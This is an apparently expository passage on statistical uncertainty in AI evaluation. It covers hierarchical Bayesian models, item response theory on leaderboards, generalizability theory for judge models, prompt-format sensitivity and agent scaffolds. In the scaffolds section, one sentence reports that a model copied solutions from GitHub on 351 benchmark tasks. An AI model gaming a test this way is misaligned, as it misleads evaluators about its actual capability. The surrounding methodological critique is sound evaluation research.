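*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind, with software, from the UK AI Security Institute. The framework is Bayesian, so the evaluator has to choose a prior for each unknown quantity. It is meant especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

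Partial pooling is used for small samples and pulls each estimate toward the average of related ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on a 20-item benchmark, while its scores on related benchmarks average 70% and typically vary by 10 points. The 20-item score has a standard error of about 7 points, so partial pooling would move the estimate to about 84%. With 500 items, the estimate would stay close to 90%. Partial pooling helps if the benchmarks are related, but if the 20 items test something different, it pulls a correct score toward an irrelevant average.

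A regression can change the estimand, as an example from Luettgau and colleagues shows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the items gives 78%, which they consider too high because reasoning items far outnumber coding items. HiBayES puts overall performance about midway between the two domains. That differs from 78% because it is an average over domains, but 78% is still a correct average over these questions. An evaluator who wants to weight the domains equally can average 47% and 84% without a regression.

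One prior in that example seems much too tight. It gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between domains is below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the two domains turned out to be about 1.8 apart. With thousands of items, the prior hardly affects the score for each domain, but with only two domains it could strongly affect the uncertainty about their overall average. Luettgau and colleagues argue that one advantage of stating priors openly is that other researchers can criticize them.

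Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also doubtful. It applies when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model with very few results has a wide interval, which could easily contain another model's narrow one, so under this rule a lack of data could count as evidence of equality.

The team ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for general assistants, with about ten attempts per task. Their most useful finding for agents is that, on most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial regression, which draws success rates from a distribution that can be concentrated near 0% and 100%, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial regression. In the published equations, each combination of model, task and reasoning effort has its own success rate, so the better fit may also reflect tasks that suit some models more than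 others.

A follow-up paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared HiBayES with simpler methods. When the amount of data changed, HiBayES's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort moved a quarter as much as those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. Stability is useful when each run is expensive, but it doesn't prove accuracy, since a strong prior would also keep a wrong estimate stable. The paper notes that hierarchical regressions are still rarely used in AI evaluation.

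### A thousand models that are closer to fifty

IRT needs results from many models, and public leaderboards have results from thousands. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted a two-parameter IRT model to the MMLU answers of 1,000 open-weight language models. When they split the language models randomly into two halves and fitted each half separately, the two sets of estimated item difficulties had a correlation of 0.99.

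But the 1,000 entries included only 869 distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from 50 combinations of model family and size. Many leaderboard entries are slightly altered copies of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes any statistic calculated over models look too certain. If all the entries in each combination behaved identically, a standard error based on 1,000 models would be about 4.5 times too small.

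Paquin and Jain report their model-level results for the 869 checkpoints as well, and consider the duplication harmless for item difficulties. That seems right for describing this set of models but is less clear for new families. When they compared models of similar overall ability, 30% to 45% of items were noticeably easier or harder for the Mixtral, Solar or Yi families than for Llama. An item's difficulty therefore depends partly on which families are on the leaderboard. The high correlation between the random halves does not rule this out, because both halves contained the same families.

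Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *AI Cartography*, a study of more than 4,000 leaderboard models. They call it pseudo-replication and warn that it makes the results look too precise and biases the estimated structure toward the dominant model families.

### What a single ability score hides

Using a single ability score means assuming that a more able model has a better chance on each item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, using 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. The interactions in the title are cases where some models do better or worse on particular items than their overall ability and the items' difficulty would suggest.

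The clearest example is Web of Lies, a task with 250 yes-or-no questions. The model BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "yes" right and all 128 with the answer "no" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. They scored 49% and 51%, so their ability scores for this task would be nearly the same, even though they got none of the same questions right.

Across the whole benchmark, a version of Phi-3 got 3,253 items right and a DeepSeek model got 3,239. Their totals differed by only 14, but on 2,158 items exactly one of them was right. This count is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it looks, because two models with the same 56% chance of getting each item right would disagree on about half of the items by luck alone.

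To model the interactions, Luo and colleagues gave each language model and each item a position on a map and subtracted the distance between them from the log-odds of success. They also added a term for how well each model does when the correct answer is, for instance, "yes" or "A". Adding the map improved predictions of answers left out of the fit, even when these answer terms were already included. In a test on 100 models, the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome rose from about 70% to 72%. The interactions are real, but on average, including them improves predictions only modestly over the simpler terms.

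The answer terms matter more for rankings. When the researchers removed them from the scores, Phi fell from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. The median change was 61 places. The adjustment removes a tendency that has little to do with reasoning, but it may not make the ranking fairer. In a separate test of 17 models, a similar adjustment lowered the ranking's correlation with one obtained by scoring the text of the answers instead of their letters, from 0.98 to 0.88.

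Luo and colleagues conclude that choosing a ranking requires a stated target. If users will ask a model yes-or-no questions, its tendency to say "yes" affects how well it serves them, and the score should include that tendency. A researcher who wants to measure reasoning alone has a reason to adjust for the tendency, but would still have to show that the adjusted score measures only reasoning.

Paquin and Jain tested a simpler alternative to a single ability, giving each model one ability for science and mathematics (STEM) and another for all other subjects. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, and 83.5% of the models were about equally good at both. A small group of reasoning-tuned models, including Qwen2-72B, were clearly better at STEM. A single number is therefore a fair summary of most models on this leaderboard, but not of the models that were clearly better at STEM.

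### Checking the assumptions

A residual is the difference between the actual result and the fitted chance of success. If the assumptions hold, residuals should show no pattern. Researchers can test whether answers are independent by correlating the residuals for each pair of items across models. This correlation, called Yen's Q3, is positive when models that do unexpectedly well on one item also tend to do unexpectedly well on the other. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which describes a test for human students, reviewed the content of pairs with a Q3 above 0.2 or below −0.2. It found two such pairs and kept all the items.

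AI researchers do not always test the assumptions they state. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) names Yen's Q3 as an appropriate check but leaves it for later work. Passing a check of one assumption doesn't confirm the others. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a single factor explains the correlations between items in each MMLU subject, and notes that a good result would not show that better models do better on every item.

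Evaluators can also simulate results from the fitted regression and compare them with the real ones. The chemistry model always solves 104 items, never solves 24, and has an even chance on the other 72. A GLMM with an ability of 2 and a σ of 3.3 matches this model's average score and both variances. With five trials per item, that GLMM would produce about 32 items with two or three successes, but the real test would produce about 45, so the bell curve has the wrong shape. Evaluators could not detect this from the average and the variances alone.

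This comparison needs repeated trials. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models in 54 languages, left out one interaction because it had only one result for each combination of model, benchmark and language, which made the interaction impossible to separate from noise. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) repeats each item partly for this reason. A single unexpected failure may be due to chance, but if a model fails an item ten times out of ten when its fitted chance of success is 80%, the regression is wrong about that item.

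Held-out prediction guards against a regression flexible enough to fit noise. The researcher hides some results, fits the regression to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the hidden ones. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the abilities behind a leaderboard. The most flexible had one general ability plus a separate but correlated ability for each benchmark. It matched the observed correlations between items slightly better than the others. But given one right and one wrong answer from the hidden data, it assigned the right one a higher probability of being correct only 77% of the time. A version with uncorrelated abilities did so 95% of the time.

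With enough data, even a trivial improvement in prediction can be statistically significant. Paquin and Jain held out about 700,000 answers, and their model predicted them better with two abilities than with one. The improvement was more than eight standard errors, but it was equivalent to raising the probability assigned to each result by only about 0.03%.

Researchers should choose which data to hold out based on the estimand. Holding out scattered answers tests predictions for models and items already in the data. Researchers should hold out whole items to test a claim about new items, and every model in a family to test a claim about a new model family.

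Bayesian regressions need a further check that the computation has converged. Luettgau and colleagues recommend running the computation several times from different starting points and confirming that the runs agree. Agreement doesn't show that the model itself is right. Paquin and Jain discarded one regression, which estimated how the effects of nine text features on difficulty differ between STEM and other subjects. Running it for longer reversed the sign of two of the nine differences. Its intervals were also about ten times narrower than standard errors from a more robust method.

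### Reporting more than one analysis

Often several regressions are defensible and checks cannot settle which is best, so the evaluator can report them side by side. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. The first regression had a term for each subject but none for each question, so it did not account for all six models answering the same questions. Its standard error for the gap between two models was 1.57 points. Adding a term for each question reduced the standard error to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from an ordinary paired test.

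Leaving a term out of a statistical model can also make results look too good. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short answers, found that simpler regressions could lead to overly optimistic conclusions because they treated real differences between items as noise.

Even correctly specified methods can disagree in close cases. After correction for multiple comparisons, the paired tests found three significant gaps among the six models. The full regression confirmed two of them, but the third's p-value of 0.0034 was just above the threshold of 0.0033. A reader who saw only one analysis would not know how fragile the third result was. Mandujano Reyes recommends reporting both the simple and the full analysis, and checking any regression that treats right-or-wrong scores as ordinary numbers against a logistic one like the GLMM above.

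METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines the assumptions behind a widely quoted measure. METR, an independent evaluation group, uses a logistic regression to estimate the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Correcting a mistake in one technical setting cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR then fits alternative regressions to show how much each assumption matters.

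Alternative models are especially informative when a claim goes beyond the data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a blog post, fitted four growth curves to METR's results using a form of IRT. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. An interval from any one curve would leave out the uncertainty about which curve is right.

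### When the extra assumptions are worth it

Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy, with a difficulty of −1, and half are hard, with a difficulty of 1. To save money, a developer tests a new model on 1,000 easy questions only, and it gets 88% right. The GLMM estimates the model's ability as 1 and predicts that it would get 50% of the hard questions right, with a margin of error of about 5 points. But suppose the hard questions cover topics on which this model is unusually weak, and it would get only 30% right. Testing it on more easy questions would narrow the interval around 50% without moving it closer to 30%. A random sample of 100 hard questions would have a wider margin of error, about 9 points, but its interval would be centered near 30%.

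For a single model that has answered every item on a test of a few hundred questions, the simple average and its standard error are usually enough. The GLMM is a little more precise in this case, but the evaluator has to check its assumptions. It is more useful when models have answered different subsets of the items, when results have several layers, or when the evaluator wants to find faulty questions and decide whether to add items or repeat existing ones.

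Even then, it makes sense to calculate the simple average wherever the data allow it. NIST found that the two approaches give similar estimates when the GLMM is well specified, so a large gap between them may mean that the GLMM is misspecified. The evaluator should find the reason for the gap before publishing the narrower interval.

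## Uncertainty from judges, prompts and agent software

Neither a simple average nor a GLMM can measure the effect of something that stayed the same throughout a test. If one judge model graded every answer, the results contain no information about how another judge would have graded them, and the confidence interval omits that uncertainty. The same is true of a test that used only one prompt or, for agents, only one scaffold.

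Suppose the developer replaces the multiple-choice chemistry test with questions that need written answers, and a judge model marks each answer right or wrong. Some judges are stricter than others. If the choice of judge typically moves the score 2 percentage points above or below the average across judges, it has a variance of 0.02², or 0.0004. With a variance of 0.20 per item, n items and J judges, the variance of the score is

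0.20/n + 0.0004/J.

The usual standard error includes only the first term. The table's last column shows how often a 95% interval based on this standard error would contain the average score across judges and questions of this kind.

| Items | Judges | Usual standard error | Full standard error | Coverage of the usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.2 points | 3.7 points | 90% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 62% |
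| 20,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 24% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 83% |

With one judge, the full standard error never falls below 2.0 points, however many items the developer adds. Extra items only narrow the usual interval around the score this judge would give. If that score is what the developer wants to know, the second term drops out and the usual interval is correct.

### Generalizability theory

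Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 to deal with this problem in educational and psychological testing, where a student's grade depends partly on who grades the work. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to apply the theory to models used as judges.

The researcher first decides what the scores should tell apart, such as students or AI models, and lists the factors that could reasonably have been different, such as the judge, the wording of its prompt and the run. The researcher then runs a pilot study that tries every combination of these factors. A mixed regression estimates a variance for each factor and each interaction between factors. For example, an interaction between answers and judges means that judges disagree about which answers are better, in addition to any differences in how strict they are.

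To predict the error of a new design, the researcher divides each variance by the number of conditions the design averages over. For example, the researcher divides the variance between judges by the number of judges, and the variance from the interaction between prompts and judges by the number of prompts times the number of judges.

Kishore's worked example uses simulated ratings, not ratings from real judges. Three judges rate written requests by 120 learners of English. Each judge uses four wordings of the same prompt and rates the requests five times with each. When one judge repeats its ratings with one wording, the runs agree closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the generalizability coefficient for a single rating is only 0.74, which means that 74% of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between the learners' answers rather than from the choice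 of judge, prompt or run.

| Prompts | Judges | Runs | Ratings per answer | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Disagreement between judges about which answers are better is the largest source of error, at 9.5% of the total. Repeating the same set-up reduces error least because run-to-run variation is only 6.7%.

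A judge that takes half a point off every answer does not change the ranking, so the coefficients in the table do not include this kind of strictness as error. It matters when the result depends on the level of the score, such as when there is a pass mark. Including it lowers the coefficient for a single rating from 0.74 to 0.67.

The method's main weakness is that three judges provide little information about judges in general. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance in strictness between judges is 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.14. Prompt wordings are easy to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten. Suitable judges are harder to find, so an evaluator may have to limit the claim to the judges in the test.

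### Total evaluation error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the theory to real judges under the name "total evaluation error". One of its datasets has 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges rated whether each answer was safe, using five prompt wordings and eight repeats. MLCommons, which publishes the benchmark, funded the work.

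The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance of the average safety score, or 73% when the judges' interactions with answers and prompts are included. The wording of the prompt had almost no effect by itself. In this study and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

Messing also showed coverage falling as data grow, using 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Three judges compared the answers in each pair under five prompts, and Messing treated the average over all 15 judge-prompt combinations as the truth. The usual 95% intervals from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs but contained the truth only 78% of the time with 2,000. The corrected intervals stayed at or above 95% coverage. They were somewhat wider than this target required because they also allowed for judges and prompts outside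 the 15 combinations.

Messing proposes running a small pilot that varies the factors likely to matter, then designing the main test around the results. For AILuminate, using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running all five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Without spending more, an evaluator could reduce the error by only 9%, by using fewer items and more judges.

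The best design also differs between benchmarks. On MMLU, which is multiple choice and needs no judge, Messing found that items accounted for about 80% of the variance. The pilot therefore suggested adding items first and varying the prompt only after all 200 available items had been used. With larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of running each item once with one prompt.

### Judges that compare models

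Leaderboards use judges to compare models, so a judge's strictness does no harm if it is the same for every model. A judge that favors particular models is still a problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measures this favoritism with about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each). Nine judges each scored the systems' answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

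If V is the variance between systems and I is the variance of the interaction between systems and judges, then the coefficient for a test with one judge can never exceed

V / (V + I).

The number of items does not appear in this formula, so adding items cannot raise the ceiling. On questions from the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60. Researchers often aim for 0.80, which would take 25 judges with 30 items. But the nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to just under 0.80, and five judges were enough to reach the 0.80 target. On the other three sets of questions, one current judge could exceed 0.80. The severity of the problem therefore depends on which judges an evaluator would accept.

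Anand also calculated that, with one judge and MT-Bench's usual 80 questions, two systems must score 0.54 points apart on the five-point scale for the gap to be statistically significant. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand found were smaller, with a median of 0.17. That comparison is probably too harsh, since it uses all nine judges and a generic scoring guide. A paper may also compare two versions of one model, and a judge might favor or penalize both alike. Still, a result from one judge does not establish that another would agree.

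Changing the judge's task can help more than adding judges. On matched data, MT-Bench's instructions, which include a ten-point scale and some reference answers, reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. When judges chose the better of two answers, the ceiling was 0.99, although this part of the study covered only 11 systems and four judges. With those judges, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, so an evaluator has to run each comparison in both orders.

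In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) aim to reproduce the average score of a fixed panel of five judges without having every judge grade every question. They shuffle the questions and rotate through the judges, so that each grades an equal share. Differences in average strictness then cancel out, and the method needs only as many judgments as a single judge would make.

They tested this on five models that also served as the judges. On MT-Bench, three different models came first depending on the judge. With five judgments per question, a single judge picked a different winner from the full panel in 51% of simulated tests, while rotating judges did so in 20%. Having all five judges grade the same answer did so in 27%, more often than rotation because it left no budget for sampling other answers from the model.

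These studies treat judges differently because they have different targets.

| Study | What the score should estimate | Does a judge's overall strictness count as error? |
|---|---|---|
| Messing | The average score under judges and prompts in general | Yes |
| Anand | Differences between systems under judges in general | No, because it affects every system equally |
| Zhu and colleagues | Each model's average score from five particular judges | Yes, unless every judge grades an equal share |

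Anand argues that Messing's approach addresses the quality of labels, not whether a benchmark can separate systems. That objection is fair for a leaderboard, but Messing's target is the right one for a safety team that must keep unsafe answers below 1%. Such a team needs to know the level of the score, and a lenient judge could let a dangerous model pass.

Averaging over judges removes only the errors on which they differ. In Kishore's simulation, every judge gave longer answers extra credit, and this bias did not show up in any of the reliability statistics. Anand found a similar limit with article summaries that human experts had also graded. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Evaluators therefore also need people to grade a sample of the answers.

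### Prompt wording

Researchers disagree about how much prompt wording matters. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions about images, using 48 prompt formats. The formats differed only in details such as whether the options were labeled "A" or "a" and whether a dot or a bracket followed the label. On one dataset, changing the format moved LLaVA-OV from second-to-last place to first, with a difference in accuracy of nearly 50 points.

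Part of the cause is how language models split text into chunks. Some models merge a bracket and a letter into the single chunk "(A", so the letter the model is supposed to give as its answer never appears by itself in the prompt. Format also affects newer models. GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% on one dataset depending on the format, though it beat the smaller GPT-5.2-nano in all 48 formats.

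*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and attributed much of the apparent prompt sensitivity to crude scoring, such as scripts that reject correct answers written in an unexpected form.

Messing's MMLU results support this explanation. Four prompt wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran too long and were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording because it changed the required form of the answer. An evaluator who sees a large prompt effect should read some of the replies before treating the effect as random error.

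Wording also matters less for rankings if it affects all models alike. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing benchmark questions changed models' accuracy but left their rankings largely the same.

There may be no simple rule for choosing a good judge prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts on six features, including length and how the prompt described the judge's role. None of the features predicted agreement between different judges better than chance. Trying several wordings is safer than relying on one that looks sensible.

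### Agent scaffolds

Scaffolds can change scores a great deal. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Small tests can make such effects look larger than they are. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points, a difference of only four of 15 customer-service tasks. Rerunning another model with nothing changed moved its score by two tasks.

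The largest of these studies is *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, from October 2026. It covers 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, across nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It counts a model run at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. The table gives the approximate share of the variance from each source.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some tasks are harder than others | 33% |
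| Some benchmarks are harder than others | 26% |
| Unexplained variation | 24% |
| Scaffolds suit some tasks better than others | 5% |
| Some models are better overall | 3% |
| Everything else | 9% |

The two largest components hardly matter for rankings, because a hard task is hard for every model that attempts it. Rankings suffer when a model's advantage depends on the scaffold. If V is now the variance between models, I the variance of the interaction between models and scaffolds, and S the number of scaffolds, then even unlimited tasks cannot raise the coefficient for one benchmark above

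V / (V + I/S).

The study estimated this ceiling for each benchmark. The table shows the estimates for four benchmarks, along with the coefficient for ranking complete systems (a model together with its scaffold).

| Benchmark | Ranking models, current tasks | Ranking models, unlimited tasks | Ranking complete systems, current tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |
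| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |

Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and adding more would barely help show which model is better in general, although the same results rank complete systems very reliably. Across all nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most about 0.10.

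The individual figures are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on just one benchmark. For Online-Mind2Web, the study estimated that agreement between two scaffolds on the ranking of models would be 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. These agreement coefficients would be lower for models with similar abilities, even if the benchmark were no worse.

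Scaffolds matter less in some evaluations. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that changing the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy for models with downloadable weights. Most systems now score above 90% on this revised benchmark, which leaves little room for a scaffold to improve accuracy. The revision also blocked internet access, after one model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. Some of the scaffold effects on older benchmarks may therefore reflect how easily an agent could look up the answers.

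Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers 22,198 trials of 17 models in six scaffolds. After allowing for how good each model and scaffold was overall, particular model-scaffold pairings still typically moved scores by 3.5 points. If an evaluator tests two models in one scaffold to judge which is better in general, this effect alone gives the gap between their scores a margin of error of 9.7 points (1.96 × √2 × 3.5), however many tasks there are. Messing's intervals separate none of the 16 neighboring pairs of models, compared with four for the leaderboard's own intervals.

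### Averaging over a factor or fixing it

Whether to average over a factor depends on the claim. An airline that will run one model in one scaffold should hold both fixed in its evaluation, because any advantage from the combination is part of what it is buying. A researcher who says one model is a better agent than another implies the result would hold in other reasonable scaffolds, so the researcher should test several.

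The same reasoning applies to prompts and settings. A company with a finished product should test the prompt it will use. Messing treats temperature as fixed, like the dose of a drug.

Treating a factor as fixed makes the statistics look better. In Kishore's example, treating the three judges as the only ones of interest raises the coefficient for the largest design from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure is correct for a claim about how these three judges rate the answers, but misleading if the evaluator describes the result as the quality of the answers in general.

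Averaging over different judges, prompts or scaffolds makes sense only if readers would accept them as equivalent. A paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different test, and a judge nobody would choose adds irrelevant disagreement. Scaffolds are hard to treat as equivalent because developers often build them for particular models or benchmarks. An average over six of them may not describe any setup that anyone would use, and a separate score for each scaffold is then more informative.

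### What to do on a small budget

Narrowing the claim takes the least work. Claiming that "Model A scores 70% as graded by this judge with this prompt" requires no extra runs, and readers can decide whether that judge is good enough for their purposes.

Splitting the grading among several judges costs little more than using one. A developer with 2,000 written answers could give 500 to each of four judges and still pay for only 2,000 judgments. The standard error, when generalizing to other judges, would fall from 2.2 points to about 1.4. When comparing models, the developer should have the same judge grade every model's answer to a given question. The developer can rotate prompt wordings across questions in the same way.

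To measure precisely how much the judges differ, which rotation does not do, the developer can have all four judges grade the same 100 stored answers. This takes 400 judgments and no new answers from the model under test. The developer may also want to check that repeated judgments are new. Anand found that a service between the researcher and the judges returned saved replies for 99.8% of repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

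Anand calculates that when every judge grades every item, a single run is best at every budget examined. For MT-Bench, the best use of 120 judgments was 30 items with four judges, and the best use of 1,080 was 108 items with ten judges.

For agents, evaluators can often use fewer tasks and spend the savings on testing another scaffold. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, rankings from random subsets of 15 tasks per benchmark had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, at 82% lower cost. For claims about agents' general ability, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75.

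An evaluator who can test only one scaffold can use a variance estimate from earlier work. If an agent's score has a standard error of 3.2 points from the choice of tasks, and Messing's estimate for the pairing of model and scaffold is 3.5 points, adding the variances gives a combined standard error of 4.7 points. Messing's estimate may not suit a different benchmark, so the evaluator should report the standard error with and without it and cite its source.

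## From a test score to a claim about capability

Even if a developer accounts for variation across items, judges, prompts and scaffolds, the result is still an interval around a score. The government in the chemistry example wants to know whether the model is good at chemistry, and no standard error covers the step from the score to that conclusion. A model could score 70% because it is good at chemistry or because it memorized some of the questions, and the usual interval would be the same in both cases.

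### Every score assumes a theory of capability

*Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that a benchmark result is an inference rather than a direct measurement, and is evidence of a capability only under some theory of what being capable means. For a program that detects a rare disease, the theory is obvious. The program should catch the disease when it is present and raise few false alarms. Evaluators therefore know to distrust plain accuracy, since a program that never diagnosed anyone would nearly always be right. A general-purpose model has no single job like this. One question may require facts, command of language and several kinds of reasoning, and a wrong answer doesn't show which was missing.

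Nearly all published scores rely on classical test theory, which dates from the early 20th century:

observed score = true score + random error.

Classical test theory treats a test score as a true score plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to the true score, and it counts every question as equally informative. Item response theory instead treats ability as a hidden quantity, so two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they miss different questions. A cognitive diagnostic model lists separate skills and the questions that need them. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, takes addition and subtraction. In the strict version, an AI model with both skills answers correctly unless it slips, and one that lacks either can only guess. A Bayesian network adds links between skills, so evidence about one changes the estimate of another.

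Researchers developed these theories for people, whose mistakes are arguably close to random. Jo and Wilson think AI models break that assumption, because wording, settings and context shift their results in consistent directions. For a single question, they extend the classical equation to

score = ability + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(context) + random error.

Running more trials averages out only the random variation between trials. To estimate ability from the score, an evaluator has to assume that the effect of wording averages to zero across all the natural ways of asking the question. Most benchmarks word each question only one way, and the same few people often write the questions, so nobody can check this assumption. Adding more questions in the same style doesn't remove the effect of that style from the average.

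### What happens when the theory changes

Jo and Wilson first choose a theory and then derive the estimator from it. For average accuracy, they use a bootstrap that keeps each question together with its rewordings. For item response theory, they start from questions whose difficulty is already known, which lets them choose the most informative question to ask next. For the two skill theories, they combine results across tasks using a map of which tasks need which skills.

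One study tried all four theories on seven small open models and eight tasks, with 20 rewordings of each question. Accuracy and item response theory mostly gave the same rankings. But one Qwen model that was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether words belong to a category got a lower ability estimate for sarcasm, because the sarcasm questions were easier.

The skill estimates depended more on the theory. Several models were poor at recommending movies. In the diagnostic model, only weak social reasoning could explain this. The Bayesian network also included a skill for world knowledge, which explained part of the poor performance, so its scores for social reasoning were markedly higher. Both analyses used the same answers, and a paper could have reported either score as the models' "social reasoning".

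Rewording the questions moved a model's accuracy on a task by up to 15 points, and the direction varied with the model and the task. On a causal judgment task, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters beat the 4-billion version with the original wording but lost to it with the rewordings. Some of this variation may come from crude scoring, since Jo and Wilson extracted answers by pattern matching. Accuracy generally shifted less for GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, by up to about 8 points on movie recommendation.

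Their figures for single questions are less convincing. Results on a question typically deviated by 10 to 50 points across wordings, but they seem to have collected only one answer per wording. With one answer each, a model with an even chance of answering correctly on every wording would deviate by 50 points even if the wording had no effect.

Jo and Wilson argue that using a benchmark even as a rough guide means treating some variation as meaningful and some as noise. They are answering the objection that benchmarks are quick engineering guides and need no theory. That objection seems right for an engineer who reruns the same 200 questions after an update, but it fails once the developer quotes the score in an announcement about scientific reasoning.

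Another objection is that predicting real-world results matters more than naming hidden skills. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction is the final test, but think an explicit theory helps show what a score predicts.

One proposal is a short "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score should mean, whether the tasks divide into skills, and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed. Evaluators are also asked to repeat the analysis under another plausible theory. Repeating the analysis takes the most work, but it is the step that would have exposed the disagreement over social reasoning.

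### From a broad idea to a number

A theory of capability links an ability to answers, but evaluators still have to specify which ability they mean. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a four-level framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. The table applies the four levels to the claim that a model "can do graduate-level science".

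| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the phrase | Knowing facts, solving problems, designing experiments, spotting the flaw in a paper |
| Systematized concept: an explicit definition tied to things an evaluator can observe | Correctly answers written questions in physics, chemistry and biology that experts in the field can answer and other educated people mostly can't |
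| Instrument: the procedure that produces the numbers | The 198 items of GPQA-Diamond, a prompt, a script that finds the chosen letter, and the mean |
| Measurement | 70% |

Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. The benchmark MATH refers to "problem-solving abilities" and FrontierMath refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research, yet people use both to measure mathematical reasoning. Writing down the second level separates disputes about the definition from disputes about its implementation. A chemist who hasn't read any code can object that the definition above leaves out laboratory work, and an engineer can find a bug in the scoring script without having a view on what science is.

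Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for validity, and four of them can be illustrated with the science claim. Scientists can judge whether the definition and the questions cover what matters (content validity). The scores should agree with those from other sound science tests (convergent validity) and should not vary with things unrelated to science (discriminant validity). Some mathematics benchmarks have failed the check for discriminant validity, because scores rose with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data. The scores should also predict something outside the test, such as whether a model's analyses prove reliable when researchers use them (predictive validity).

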